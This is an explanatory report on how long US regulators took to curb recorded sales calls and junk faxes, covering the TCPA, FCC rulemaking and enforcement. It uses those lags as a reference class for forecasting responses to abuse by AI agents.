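# How long regulators take to respond to abusive communication technologies

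## What counts as a regulatory response, and when does the clock start?

Regulatory lag is the time from when a harmful use of a technology appears to when a rule, or working enforcement of a rule, curbs it. Machines that dial numbers and play a recording, fax machines, predictive dialers (which ring many numbers at once and pass the answered calls to a salesperson), bulk email and internet calling all made it cheaper to reach strangers. Sellers and swindlers adopted them, recipients complained, and legislators and agencies responded years later. AI agents, meaning AI systems that call, email or buy for a user without approval of each step, are the newest cheap way to reach people. The older cases are the closest we have to evidence on how long regulators will take to respond to the abuse of AI agents.

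That evidence is only as reliable as its dates. A state ban, an act of Congress, a regulation and a large fine can each be counted as "the response", and they may be decades apart.

### Who can act in the United States

Congress writes statutes but often leaves the details to agencies, partly because agencies have the technical expertise. Regulations written under this delegated authority can carry the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

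The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates how callers use the telephone network and protects the privacy of the people they reach, whether by fax, autodialer, recording or live voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates what callers say and do to make a sale. A salesperson who invents a prize is therefore mainly the FTC's responsibility, while a machine that ties up a hospital line is mainly the FCC's. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing* (2004), statute bars the FTC from regulating banks, insurers and common carriers such as telephone companies, so only the FCC can hold those callers to a telemarketing rule.

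States pass their own telemarketing laws for calls within their borders, and can do so before Congress acts. Individuals can also sue under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricted recorded calls, autodialers and unsolicited fax advertisements. They may do so, usually in a small claims court, if they have told a company to stop calling and then get more than one call from it within a year.

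### Speed and force

A statute has the most force, but many statutes only instruct an agency to write the operative rules, so the wait often continues after the president signs. President Clinton signed the Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act on 16 August 1994. The FTC adopted the required rule on 15 August 1995, and it took effect on 31 December 1995, sixteen months after the signing.

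To write a rule of this kind, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), respond to them, publish the final text and then wait at least 30 more days. Those steps could fit into a few months, but the agency also has to prepare its analysis and, for significant rules at most agencies, send the draft through a White House review. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is small and old, so these figures are only a rough guide. Once in force, a valid legislative rule binds the public and the courts as a statute does, although a court can strike it down and Congress can overturn it.

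An agency can skip most of this process by announcing that an old law already covers the new tool. Interpretive rules and policy statements need no notice or comment period, but they carry less legal force. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, six to three in a TCPA case, that an agency's reading of a statute does not bind district courts in civil enforcement proceedings (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). Judges must interpret the statute themselves and give the agency "appropriate respect". The Regulatory Review's *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025) treats the decision as an extension of a 2024 ruling that ended the courts' default deference to reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. A reinterpretation can still influence cautious companies from the day it appears, but any judge who disagrees with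 it can reject it.

Enforcement actions need no new law, but they can still take years. In 2018 news reports exposed abuses of customer location data that mobile carriers had passed to outside firms. The FCC issued penalties in 2024 of about $12 million for Sprint, $47 million for Verizon, $57 million for AT&T and $80 million for T-Mobile. The carriers paid under protest and sued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure, eight to one, because such orders are not binding. A company owes the money only after the Justice Department wins a new trial before a jury. Until then, no interest builds up, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) raises the possibility that more companies will now decline to pay and wait to see whether the government sues.

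### Five milestones

"The government responded in year X" is therefore too vague for measuring response times. Five milestones, each with a test for whether it has been met, make the dates comparable.

| Milestone | Test | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The year sellers could first buy the tool or service for the abusive use, or the year the press or officials first reported the abuse as widespread, whichever came first | The invention of the machine; an isolated stunt |
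| First complaint or petition | The date of the earliest document that asks a body with power over the abuse to act on it | Letters to newspapers; complaints to the seller |
| First local rule | The year the first state or other sub-national law naming the tool or the practice took effect (the year of enactment, if the record gives no other) | Failed bills; general fraud statutes |
| National rule | The date the first nationwide law or regulation naming the tool or the practice took effect | Signing and adoption dates; industry codes |
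| Effective enforcement | The first year of a fall in a published count of the abuse, if the fall lasted at least two years; where nobody kept a count, the first of two successive years in which authorities both imposed and collected penalties | One large fine; a penalty nobody paid |

The two-year floor is a convention that keeps a dip of a few months from being counted as a solution. The word "collected" matters because an FCC penalty order on its own now amounts to a request for money. Agency reinterpretations of old law fall between rules and advice, so they need their own date and label.

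In an invented example, a firm starts selling a device in 1970 that plays advertisements through other people's doorbells. A residents' association petitions the federal government in 1971, and one state bans the device in 1973. A nationwide ban takes effect in 1982, but sellers ignore it, and complaints do not fall permanently until 1995. Measured from the device's emergence, the lag is 3 years to the first local rule, 12 to the national rule, and 25 to effective enforcement. A lobbyist for the sellers could accurately cite the 3-year figure, and a consumer group the 25-year one. Starting the clock at the petition shortens each lag by one year. A lag is therefore meaningful only if both its start and end points are stated.

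### Base rates, reference classes and open cases

Forecasting from lags also requires terms such as *base rate* and *reference class*. A doctor who wants to predict when a patient will go home after an operation can look at earlier patients. If 90 out of 100 went home within a week, the base rate is 90 percent. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The 100 patients are the reference class, the cases the doctor chose as comparable. A reference class of only patients over eighty would give a different base rate, and no formula determines which class is right.

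Suppose one more patient is still in the hospital on day ten. The stay will last at least ten days, but its final length is unknown. This is an *open case* (statisticians call it "censored"), and leaving it out makes stays look shorter than they are. Similarly, an abuse that emerged in year *E* and still has no effective enforcement in December 2026 has a lag of at least 2026 − *E* and belongs in the count.

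### Does law always trail technology?

Many legal writers think the delay is built in because technology changes faster than legal institutions, and the gap grows. They call this the *pacing problem*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI systems that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of its examples is the use of training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, to decide which developers must follow risk-management rules. Developers can now get more out of a model by using more computation when it runs, which a threshold on training compute may miss.

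*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the mismatch as an inequality,

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}},$$

where the left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and respond to it adequately. The paper adds a caution that the slogan about law and technology usually lacks. The inequality does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

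*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Dickinson (2026), argues that existing law on fraud, negligence, contract and consumer protection already applies to new tools, and that most apparent gaps are old wrongdoing by new means. For example, the FTC Act has long prohibited deceptive practices in any medium, which includes fake countdown timers on shopping sites. "Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes, and a statute aimed at the new version bans the same thing twice. Such a statute may also do damage, since large incumbents help to shape it and its text ages along with the technology. Dickinson does not deny that rulemaking is slow, but treats the slowness as a reason to write fewer specific rules, because a rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect, while a judge applying a broad standard can deal with the facts as they come.

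How much of this applies to phones and inboxes depends on the abuse. A caller who invents a prize commits fraud whatever machine places the call, so only enforcement is missing. A recorded advertisement for a genuine product deceives nobody, so fraud law gives the person who answers no case. Its harm is a small interruption repeated across many households. The date that matters for fraud is therefore when enforcement became effective, while for nuisance calls the date of the rule matters too.

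Dickinson's argument also affects which cases belong in the reference class. When courts deal with an abuse under old law, there is no landmark statute, so the case is easy to overlook. A list of cases drawn from famous statutes will therefore probably make the usual delay look longer than it is.

Old law can also fit new technology badly without failing altogether. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, identifies four problems: a new practice may need a special law, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Bennett Moses argues that technology-neutral wording does not prevent these problems, because drafters can only be neutral among the technologies they know about. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies therefore have to keep the rules up to date. Stretching an old rule by analogy also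 has drawbacks, and Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, discuss dangerous analogies and how analogies become entrenched once adopted.

Jones (2017) makes a more radical criticism in *Does Technology Drive Law?*. If new technology forced legal change, the same sequence should appear wherever the technology arrives. Jones looked for it in the histories of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones, and found that the process was more varied and political. For example, the United States granted a patent on a genetically modified mouse and Canada refused one, though the wording of their patent laws is almost identical. This is good evidence against the idea that a technology determines its own regulation, and a reason to be careful about applying American lags to other countries. Researchers can still count the years between two events, and Jones accepts that working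 from a technology to its problems and then to the law is a viable method.

### Splitting the lag into parts

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, takes the pacing problem as established and tries to make it measurable. The subject is robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Liu defines *governance lag* as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to address its consequences, and then divides it:

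- Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Its indicators are how often firms report, how late, and what share of deployments the reports cover.
- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the workers or regions concerned.

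Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not stop the clock. This definition is stricter than the one used in much press coverage but looser than the national-rule milestone, which a review cannot meet. For example, the FCC announced a review of its telemarketing rules in September 2002, and the national do-not-call registry took effect in October 2003, so Liu's clock would stop about a year before the national-rule clock.

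The two schemes correspond only roughly. The years from emergence to the first complaint are mostly observational lag, and the years from that complaint to the national rule are mostly institutional lag. Distributive lag has no exact counterpart for unwanted calls, but the closest is the period between the national rule and effective enforcement, which ends when relief reaches the people being called.

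Liu proposes a method but has not used it to measure any lags. In the paper's warehouse example, a review would begin when the operating hours of autonomous systems rise by more than 20 percent in a year while worker hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative. Liu also warns that officials may respond promptly to everything they can see and still be far behind if the reports cover only a small share of what is going on. Complaint counts for telephone and email abuse have this weakness, because most people who get an unwanted call can hang up and tell no one.

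## How long did recorded sales calls take to be restricted?

Businesses have sold by telephone since the 1920s, but for half a century a person had to make each call. In 1976 companies began to market a machine that dialed numbers by itself and played a recorded pitch to whoever answered. *"Junk" Telephone Calls* (1978), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, put its capacity at up to 1,000 calls a day. The machine could dial numbers in sequence, so it could also reach unlisted numbers.

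In some places the calls were also dangerous. Older telephone exchanges kept a line engaged until the caller hung up, so a person who put the phone down on a recording might be unable to call an ambulance until it finished.

### A petition, bills in Congress and five state laws

In August 1977 Walter Baer, a Rand Corporation physicist acting as a private citizen, and the Citizens Communications Center of Washington, D.C., petitioned the FCC for an inquiry into recorded sales calls. They asked the FCC to consider limiting the calls and letting households refuse them, with penalties for advertisers who called anyway. They also proposed that sales campaigns pay the full cost of their telephone service and that each recording open with a notice that a machine was calling.

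Baer (1978), in *Regulating Commercial Telephone Solicitations*, explained the petition to California's utility regulators the following March. Baer opposed a total ban because advertisers have free-speech rights and some people apparently did not mind the calls. The paper proposed an asterisk in the telephone book beside the names of people who did mind them. A law student, Morey McDaniel, had proposed a very similar idea to the same regulators in 1965. They rejected it, partly because advertisers and telephone companies pressed them to and partly because few consumers supported it.

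Baer conceded that few of the machines had apparently been sold in California. Some in the industry called the proceeding an overreaction to a problem that hardly existed. Baer replied that regulators should write the rules before the machines became entrenched.

Members of Congress introduced the Telephone Privacy Act as bills in both houses in October 1977. The bills would have let subscribers tell the telephone company that they wanted no commercial calls, and would have banned recorded sales messages longer than a minute. Violators would have risked a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail. Charities, political parties and pollsters would have been exempt. Congress passed none of the bills.

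The FCC opened its inquiry, Docket 78-100, in March 1978. It received more than 1,000 comments, most of them in favor of a ban or severe restrictions. The White House Office of Telecommunications Policy asked the FCC to look at every kind of telephone soliciting, including calls by live salespeople. In October the commissioners heard their staff's findings and asked for more information on how many sales calls crossed state lines, how the state programs were working, and what the Constitution allowed.

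State legislators moved faster. By December 1978 about 25 states had considered bills and five had passed them, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Junk Telephone Calls* (1978), a background paper for lawmakers weighing a bill of their own. The five laws differed:

| State | Rule on recorded sales calls, 1978 |
|---|---|
| Alaska | Illegal without the written consent of the person called |
| California | Legal with prior consent, or if a live person first named the business and asked permission to play the recording |
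| Florida | Illegal if a machine both dialed the number and played the message |
| Maryland | Illegal if a machine both dialed the number and played the message solely to sell something |
| Wisconsin | Illegal within the state without consent; fines of up to $500 |

The sponsor of Maryland's law, State Senator C. Lawrence Wiser, wanted to ban the machines before Marylanders had invested heavily in them. Baer made the same argument, and it persuaded five legislatures while the FCC was still collecting comments.

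### Why the FCC declined to act

The FCC ended its inquiry on 22 May 1980 without writing a rule. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's summary of the order (1981), the FCC held that it had jurisdiction over sales calls both within and between states. It concluded that uniform national rules were unnecessary, so each state could decide what to do about calls inside its borders. It predicted that there would be only a few calls between states and saw no need for federal regulation of them.

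The stated reason was therefore a forecast, and it turned out to be wrong. Long-distance rates fell by more than 40 percent in the years before 1991, which made it cheap to sell across state lines. Telemarketing sales more than quadrupled between 1984 and 1990, to an estimated $435 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report No. 102-178* (1991) gives these figures and also cites data that more than 180,000 solicitors were using the recorded-message machines to call over 7 million Americans every day. That is about 39 people per solicitor per day, so most were using their machines far below capacity, and the volume could have grown much further.

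The FCC reconsidered the issue in 1986 and again decided it did not need to act. In July 1991 its chairman, Alfred Sikes, told senators it was "not clear" that sweeping federal legislation was required, and suggested that continued monitoring might be better.

### Why state laws could not stop the calls

A state could regulate calls that began and ended inside its borders, but not calls from other states. Florida could punish a company that ran a dialer in Miami, but the company could avoid Florida's law by moving the machine to Georgia and calling the same households.

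In *Unsolicited Commercial Telephone Calls* (1978), the Virginia State Corporation Commission expected that a rise in bulk postage rates would push advertisers from the mail to recorded calls, many of them from outside Virginia, and that any state plan would be only partially effective. Thirteen years later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Report No. 102-317* (1991) described how telemarketers avoided state restrictions by putting their phone centers in another state. Some also rerouted calls between in-state and interstate lines to fall under the loosest rules.

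States kept passing laws because the FCC had left in-state calls to them and complaints were growing. The Senate Commerce Committee counted over 40 states with laws by October 1991, but that count included any restriction on unsolicited telemarketing. A month later, the House committee put the number of states with statutes on telephone marketing at "over half". Probably somewhat fewer than 40 states specifically restricted recorded calls.

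By then the variety of state laws had also become a burden on the industry. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, counted 475 privacy-related bills pending in state legislatures. The House committee argued that a federal law would spare legitimate telemarketers from meeting many different standards.

### What Congress banned

The House passed a bill in the 1989–90 Congress, but the Senate adjourned without passing it. Congress debated ten bills in all, according to *The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (Waller, Heidtke and Stewart, 2014). Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the successful one on 11 July 1991, and President Bush signed it just over five months later, on 20 December. The Congressional Research Service counts it as the first of six federal laws specifically on telemarketing.

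According to the Los Angeles Times' *Curbs on Telemarketing, 'Junk Fax' Ads Near Passage*, the White House budget office opposed the bill as unnecessary, warned of substantial costs, and argued that the FCC already had enough authority over telemarketing abuses. The 1980 order supported the last argument, although the FCC had never used that authority against recorded calls. In *Statement on Signing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, Bush (1991) said he expected the FCC to apply the law "at the least possible cost to the economy."

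Congress, in the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1991), prohibited four practices:

- using an autodialer or a recorded or artificial voice to call emergency lines, health care facilities, pagers, cell phones or any other line whose owner pays for incoming calls;
- playing a recorded or artificial voice to people at home;
- using an autodialer to tie up two or more lines of a business at once;
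- sending unsolicited advertisements by fax.

Recorded calls remain legal in an emergency or if the person called has expressly agreed to them beforehand. Recordings must identify the business responsible, and the machine must release the line within five seconds of the network's signal that the person has hung up. That signal could take up to 32 seconds to arrive, so the rule only partly solved the problem of blocked lines.

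People who receive an illegal recorded call can sue for their actual loss or $500 per call, whichever is more, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. The fixed sum gives people a reason to sue, since the loss from one unwanted call is close to nothing. Waller and colleagues conclude that private parties have done most of the enforcing, largely through class actions, and that government enforcement has been limited. The date the ban began is therefore a poor guide to when effective enforcement started.

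### What the FCC allowed back

The FCC proposed its rules in April 1992 and adopted them on 17 September, nine months after the signing. That is faster than the four-year average the GAO found for federal rules, which suggests the earlier delay had little to do with the difficulty of writing a rule.

About 240 parties commented, among them 83 newspapers and 6 consumer groups. In the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992), the commissioners exempted four kinds of recorded call to homes:

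- calls with no commercial purpose;
- commercial calls that contain no unsolicited advertisement;
- calls to people with whom the caller has an "established business relationship";
- noncommercial calls by tax-exempt nonprofit organizations.

The business exemption was broad. A relationship could arise from any voluntary two-way communication, including an inquiry that led to no purchase. It lasted until one side ended it and could extend to the company's affiliates. A household that had once called a carpet store to ask about prices could receive the store's recorded advertisements years later. One commenter objected that Congress had meant this exemption only for live callers. The commissioners acknowledged that the act did not explicitly exempt such recorded calls, but reasoned that a call from a business the person already knew did not harm their privacy.

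The commissioners also decided that people who knowingly give a business their number have in effect agreed to receive its calls, unless they say otherwise. Capturing a number with caller ID, without telling the person, did not count as consent. For sales calls generally, the commissioners required each company to keep its own do-not-call list and rejected a national one.

The Senate committee's bill covered commercial, political and charitable recordings, and the committee relied on this neutrality when it defended the bill under the First Amendment. Congress then let the FCC exempt noncommercial calls, and the FCC did, so the ban on recorded calls to homes applied mainly to advertising.

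### The lags

The act's restrictions and the FCC's rules took effect on 20 December 1992.

| Event | Date | Years since the machines went on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Machines go on sale (emergence) | 1976 | 0 |
| Petition to the FCC (first complaint) | August 1977 | 1 |
| Five state laws (first local rule) | 1978 | 2 |
| FCC declines to regulate | May 1980 | 4 |
| FCC declines again | 1986 | 10 |
| Congress passes the TCPA | December 1991 | 15 |
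| TCPA and FCC rules in force (national rule) | December 1992 | 16 |

The first local rule came about 2 years after recorded sales calls emerged. A national rule took effect about 16 years after they emerged and a little over 15 years after the petition.

The 16-year national lag depends on the starting date. Hurwitz's *Telemarketing, Technology, and the Regulation of Private Speech* dates the surge in unsolicited sales calls to the late 1980s, when dialing equipment improved and costs fell rapidly, and Waller and colleagues give the same period. Starting in 1988 would shorten the lag to 4 years, but the petition and the first state laws would then come a decade before the abuse they addressed, so the year the machines went on sale is the better start. The 16 years measure how long regulators had notice of the problem, though few people were suffering from it for much of that time.

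### Why did the national rule take so long?

Industry pressure is the most familiar explanation, and there is good evidence of it for live sales calls but only weak evidence for recorded ones. In February 1978, California's utilities commission opened two inquiries on the same day, one into the machines that made recorded calls and one into telephone selling in general. It restricted the machines before the end of the year, and the legislature ratified the decision so quickly that nobody tested whether the commission had the authority. The general inquiry lasted until November 1981 and produced no rule. Time Life Libraries, newspaper publishers, a portrait-photography chain and others fought the proposed limits on live calls, citing the First Amendment and the commission's lack of statutory power, among other arguments. The commission gave a different reason for dropping the plan. Households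 could already remove their names from the street directory that most solicitors used, and nobody who had done so had complained of further calls.

Most established sellers did not use the machines, so they had little reason to defend them. In 1991 the Direct Marketing Association did not oppose the Senate committee's bill, and the chief executives of the 50 largest telemarketing agencies supported the House version. The telephone companies had resisted Baer's petition, but they objected to the asterisk in the directory, which AT&T predicted would be very expensive and which would have covered live calls too. Covering both machines and live callers, as Baer's petition and the 1977 bills did, may have been a tactical mistake because it gave the whole industry a reason to object. This is a guess, though California's experience supports it.

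Free-speech doubts slowed the FCC more clearly. The Supreme Court had recently given commercial speech some First Amendment protection, in a case about advertising prescription drug prices, and in 1978 the FCC asked whether limits on unsolicited calls would violate it. The article in *Regulation* predicted that the First Amendment objection would fail, because the government may reasonably regulate the time, place and manner of speech. It treated equal protection, the rule that the law must treat similar people alike, as the greater risk, because the limits might apply to machines but not to live callers. These questions were among the reasons the commissioners sent their staff back to do more work in October 1978. Yet five legislatures had already acted despite them, and the California commission's one-paragraph summary of the 1980 order mentions no constitutional ground, though it may leave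 something out.

The small number of machines is the best explanation for the FCC's decision in 1980. It fits the prediction of few interstate calls and what Baer and the industry both said about sales in 1978. It does not explain the next eleven years, when the number of calls grew enormously and the FCC declined again to restrict them. The 1980 decision had no expiry date and did not require the commissioners to check whether their prediction still held.

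Complaints did not force regulators to act either. The FCC received just over 2,300 complaints about telemarketing in the year before the Senate committee's report. With 7 million recorded calls made each day, that was about one complaint per million calls, even if every complaint concerned a recording. Many more people disliked the calls than complained to the FCC. In September 1990, the Roper polling organization asked 2,000 adults about 19 annoyances. Seventy percent said that a computer phoning to sell them something was very annoying, the highest share for any item on the list.

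## How long did junk faxes take to be banned and policed?

Congress banned unsolicited fax advertisements in the same 1991 act that restricted recorded sales calls, and both restrictions took effect on 20 December 1992. Fax advertising emerged about ten years after recorded sales calls, so it went about 6 years without a national rule, compared with about 16 for the calls. Effective enforcement came much later. Complaints about junk faxes kept rising until about 2006, and email was already replacing the fax machine by the time they fell.

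### Cheap machines and other people's paper

A fax machine scans a page, sends the image over a telephone line and prints a copy at the other end. For years few American offices owned one because there was hardly anyone to send a fax to. According to Tech Monitor, Japanese manufacturers had good reason to perfect the fax because telex, the older way of sending text by wire, could not carry Japanese characters. Once these firms had saturated their home market, prices plunged and American sales took off.

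At a House hearing on 24 May 1989, a witness put American sales of fax machines at 192,000 in 1986, 465,000 in 1987 and about a million in 1988. Waller and colleagues misreport these figures in a footnote that gives two totals for 1987, almost 500,000 and nearly a million. The larger total belongs to 1988, since CAP International counted about 190,000 installations in 1986 and 460,000 in 1987, and another industry count put 1988 sales at 864,000. American offices had more than 2 million machines by the time of the hearing and 2.5 million by December, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Junk Fax Joins Junk Mail* (1989).

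Advertisers needed only a list of fax numbers. A state assemblyman told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that one Southern California firm offered a free coffee maker for 100 numbers and a Sony Watchman, a pocket television, for 1,000. A computer with a fax board, a device invented in 1985, could send the same page to every number on the list. The House Energy and Commerce Committee estimated in its November 1991 report to Congress that one advertiser's machine could easily deliver tens of thousands of faxes a week.

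Recipients paid for the printing. The special paper cost up to 10 cents a sheet, according to *Time* magazine. In a lawsuit decided in 1995, a company challenging the federal ban put the cost of a faxed page at 2 cents, while the FCC put it at 3 to 40 cents. An Orange County judge awarded one businessman 22 cents in 1991. The blocked line could cost more than the paper, because a machine printing an advertisement cannot receive an order. Some recipients retaliated. Emanuel (2025), in *Many offices and professionals see a rise in spam paper faxes*, interviewed a man who used to tape four sheets into a loop and fax it to the advertiser at three in the morning, when nobody was there to unplug the machine.

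It is uncertain when firms first sold advertising by fax. The most reasonable date is 1986, because the fax board had appeared a year earlier and fax machine sales were starting to climb. The practice must have begun by April 1989, when newspapers were reporting growing complaints. Every lag below would be a year longer if it began in 1985 and three years shorter if it began in 1989.

### Three years to a state ban, six to a national one

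Maryland's governor approved a ban on junk faxes on 25 May 1989, the day after the House hearing. It took effect on 1 July, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1989* (1989). The law let the attorney general seek up to $1,000 for each illegal fax, but it still allowed businesses to fax their existing customers.

According to Tech Monitor, Connecticut's governor hesitated over a similar bill until lobbyists for the fax advertisers jammed the governor's own machine with appeals and kept out an important message. The ban took effect on 1 October and let victims recover $200 or their actual loss, whichever was greater. Florida enacted a ban the same year, and Oregon soon had one too. Florida's ban covered only faxes sent within the state, the same weakness that the state laws on recorded calls had.

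The first federal proposals were milder. Representative Edward Markey's subcommittee considered protecting only fax owners who told their telephone company they did not want advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Told Fax Machines Need Ban on Junk* (1989). The House committee's 1991 bill left the restrictions to the FCC, and the committee described unsolicited faxing as a lawful marketing practice when properly conducted. The act Congress passed later that year was stricter. It prohibited faxing an advertisement without the recipient's "prior express invitation or permission". The fax ban, unlike the act's provision on recorded calls to homes, gave the FCC no power to make exemptions.

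The first state ban came 3 years after junk faxes emerged, and the national ban came 6 years after. The national ban was probably quick because Congress had already been working on telemarketing bills for several years, and adding faxes to one of them took little extra work. It also helped that the victims were businesses and were losing money, if only a few cents at a time. The 6-year lag is therefore weak evidence that Congress would move as fast against a new abuse that needed its own law.

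### The footnote that let businesses fax their customers

When the FCC wrote its rules in 1992, two commenters, Mr. Fax and National Faxlist, urged it not to ban unsolicited faxes. The commissioners replied in a footnote that the act gave them no discretion to create exemptions, but added that faxes from a business with an "established business relationship" with the recipient "can be deemed to be invited or permitted". As with recorded calls, a single inquiry could create such a relationship.

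The footnote never appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Junk Fax Prevention Act of 2005* (2005), but the FCC relied on it to enforce the ban until July 2003. The footnote is hard to reconcile with the act, because the House committee's bill had excluded established customers from its definition of an unsolicited advertisement and Congress left that exclusion out of the final text.

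The bans did not stop unwanted faxes. In January 1996, Maryland state senator Ida Ruben told colleagues that people could stop unwanted phone calls but "there's no way you can stop unwanted faxes" (Fernandez, 1996). By then, Maryland's ban had been in force for more than six years and the federal ban for three. Ruben proposed requiring every sender to print a toll-free number that recipients could call to refuse further faxes.

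### Lawsuits, Fax.com and uncollected fines

The recipient of an illegal fax can sue for $500 or up to $1,500, the same as for an illegal recorded call. The lower sum is 5,000 times the price of a 10-cent sheet, and lawyers could combine thousands of recipients' claims in one class action. In 2001 a Georgia judge ordered a Hooters restaurant to pay nearly $12 million for faxes that a local telemarketer had sent on its behalf. The parties later settled for about $9 million. In March 2003 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the ban violated advertisers' free-speech rights. By that September about a hundred suits were pending nationwide, roughly two dozen of them class actions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fax Advertisers Find Themselves on Receiving End* (2003).

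Junk fax lawsuits later multiplied, but it is unclear by how much. Fortune (2017), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported 44 fax lawsuits in 2009 and nearly 5,000 in 2016. The article also mentions an attorney who had filed more than 1,000 fax cases since 2003, an average of over 70 a year, which does not fit a national total of 44. The count may leave out state court cases or include suits over calls and text messages.

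The most prominent target was Fax.com, a company in Aliso Viejo, California, that sent advertisements for travel agencies, mortgage lenders and restaurants. It advertised a database of more than 30 million fax numbers. The attorneys general of California, Kentucky and Missouri sued it, as did Steve Kirsch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, who demanded $2.2 trillion from the company, its telecommunications provider and its advertisers. That is about 1.5 billion faxes at $1,500 each. In August 2002 the FCC proposed a fine of $5.4 million, its largest under the act, and finalized it in January 2004.

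The FCC issued six final fines for junk faxes from 2000 to 2005, worth over $6.9 million in all, according to the GAO's *Weaknesses in Procedures and Performance Management Hinder Junk Fax Enforcement* (2006). The Justice Department had collected none of the money by April 2006, in some cases because the companies had closed or could not be found. The same problem later arose with robocalls.

Complaints rose from about 2,200 in 2000 to more than 46,000 in 2005. Some of that increase may reflect easier reporting, since about half of the complaints by then arrived through an online form. The FCC's response did not grow with them. By law, it had to send an offender a formal warning, called a citation, and could fine only for a later violation. It issued 261 citations in those six years, covering just over 1 percent of the complaints.

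The FCC's own procedures also kept it from identifying many offenders. Enforcement staff reviewed only complaints with a copy of the fax attached. In 2005 about 60 percent of complaints had no attachment, including almost all of those filed online, where the form did not mention that one was needed. Because staff looked for repeat offenders only among complaints with attachments, they probably missed some companies they could already have fined. The FCC later reported that it had "fully addressed" about 85 percent of 102,004 alleged violations between July 2005 and July 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facsimile Advertising Rules Under the Junk Fax Prevention Act of 2005* (2007), that share included violations the FCC had found it could not act on.

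### The FCC tries to close the exception

In July 2003 the FCC reversed the position in its footnote and decided that a business would need a customer's signed, written permission before faxing an advertisement. The commissioners reasoned that Congress had meant to spare people the cost of unwanted advertising, and that a customer who has to ask a company to stop has already paid for the first fax.

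Businesses objected at once. Restaurants said the rule would stop them from faxing a menu to a caller who had asked for one. The National Association of Realtors estimated that its members would need over 67 million permissions a year for 6 million home sales, or about 11 per sale. Wholesalers expected to pay an average of $22,500 each to collect permission forms and another $20,000 a year to comply. On 18 August, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the FCC postponed it to January 2005, and later to the end of June 2005.

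Waller and colleagues point out that the menu and the house listing are poor examples, because a customer who asks for a fax has solicited it. The objection to requiring a signature was reasonable, since a caller cannot sign over the phone. But the FCC could have dropped the signature and still required permission. Congress instead restored the whole exception.

Senator Gordon Smith introduced the Junk Fax Prevention Act on 6 April 2005, and President Bush signed it on 9 July. Congress restored the exception in three months, after the FCC had failed for two years to close it. The Senate committee argued that businesses had relied on the footnote for a decade and that the new rule would suddenly make their ordinary practice illegal.

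The 2005 Act lets a business fax advertisements to anyone with whom it has an established business relationship, if it got the number from that person in the course of the relationship, or from a directory, advertisement or website where the person chose to publish it. The first page must explain how to refuse further faxes, and refusing must be free. Congress allowed the FCC to consider a time limit on the relationship, but the FCC did not set one. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Junk Faxes*, the relationship lasts until one side ends it. The new rules took effect on 1 August 2006.

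### What brought the complaints down?

The FCC became far more active after the critical GAO report. From 2006 to 2008 it issued 738 citations, about two-thirds of all the junk-fax citations it issued between 1999 and early 2014. It also proposed 78 fines in those three years, compared with 20 in all other years since the act. In 2007 it proposed about $4.7 million in fines against three companies.

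Complaints fell during this period and just after it. The FCC had received 47,704 in the year to July 2006, about as many as in 2005, so the fall probably began in late 2006 or 2007. If effective enforcement began in 2007, it came about 21 years after junk faxes emerged and about 15 years after the national ban.

The timing of the drop in complaints is the best evidence that enforcement worked. Junk-fax complaints had risen twentyfold while offices were already moving to email, so the slow retirement of fax machines does not explain why complaints suddenly fell. The industry was also small enough for a few cases to matter, since one consultant counted two dozen legitimate companies and a handful of renegades. Private suits are a less likely cause, because complaints kept climbing after the large Georgia award and the court victories of 2003. Waller and colleagues also found no drop in complaints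 after several state attorneys general sued major offenders in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

However, two changes under the 2005 Act could each have reduced complaints without the FCC's help. From August 2006 every fax advertisement to a customer had to offer a free way to refuse more, and faxes that some recipients had thought illegal were now clearly legal.

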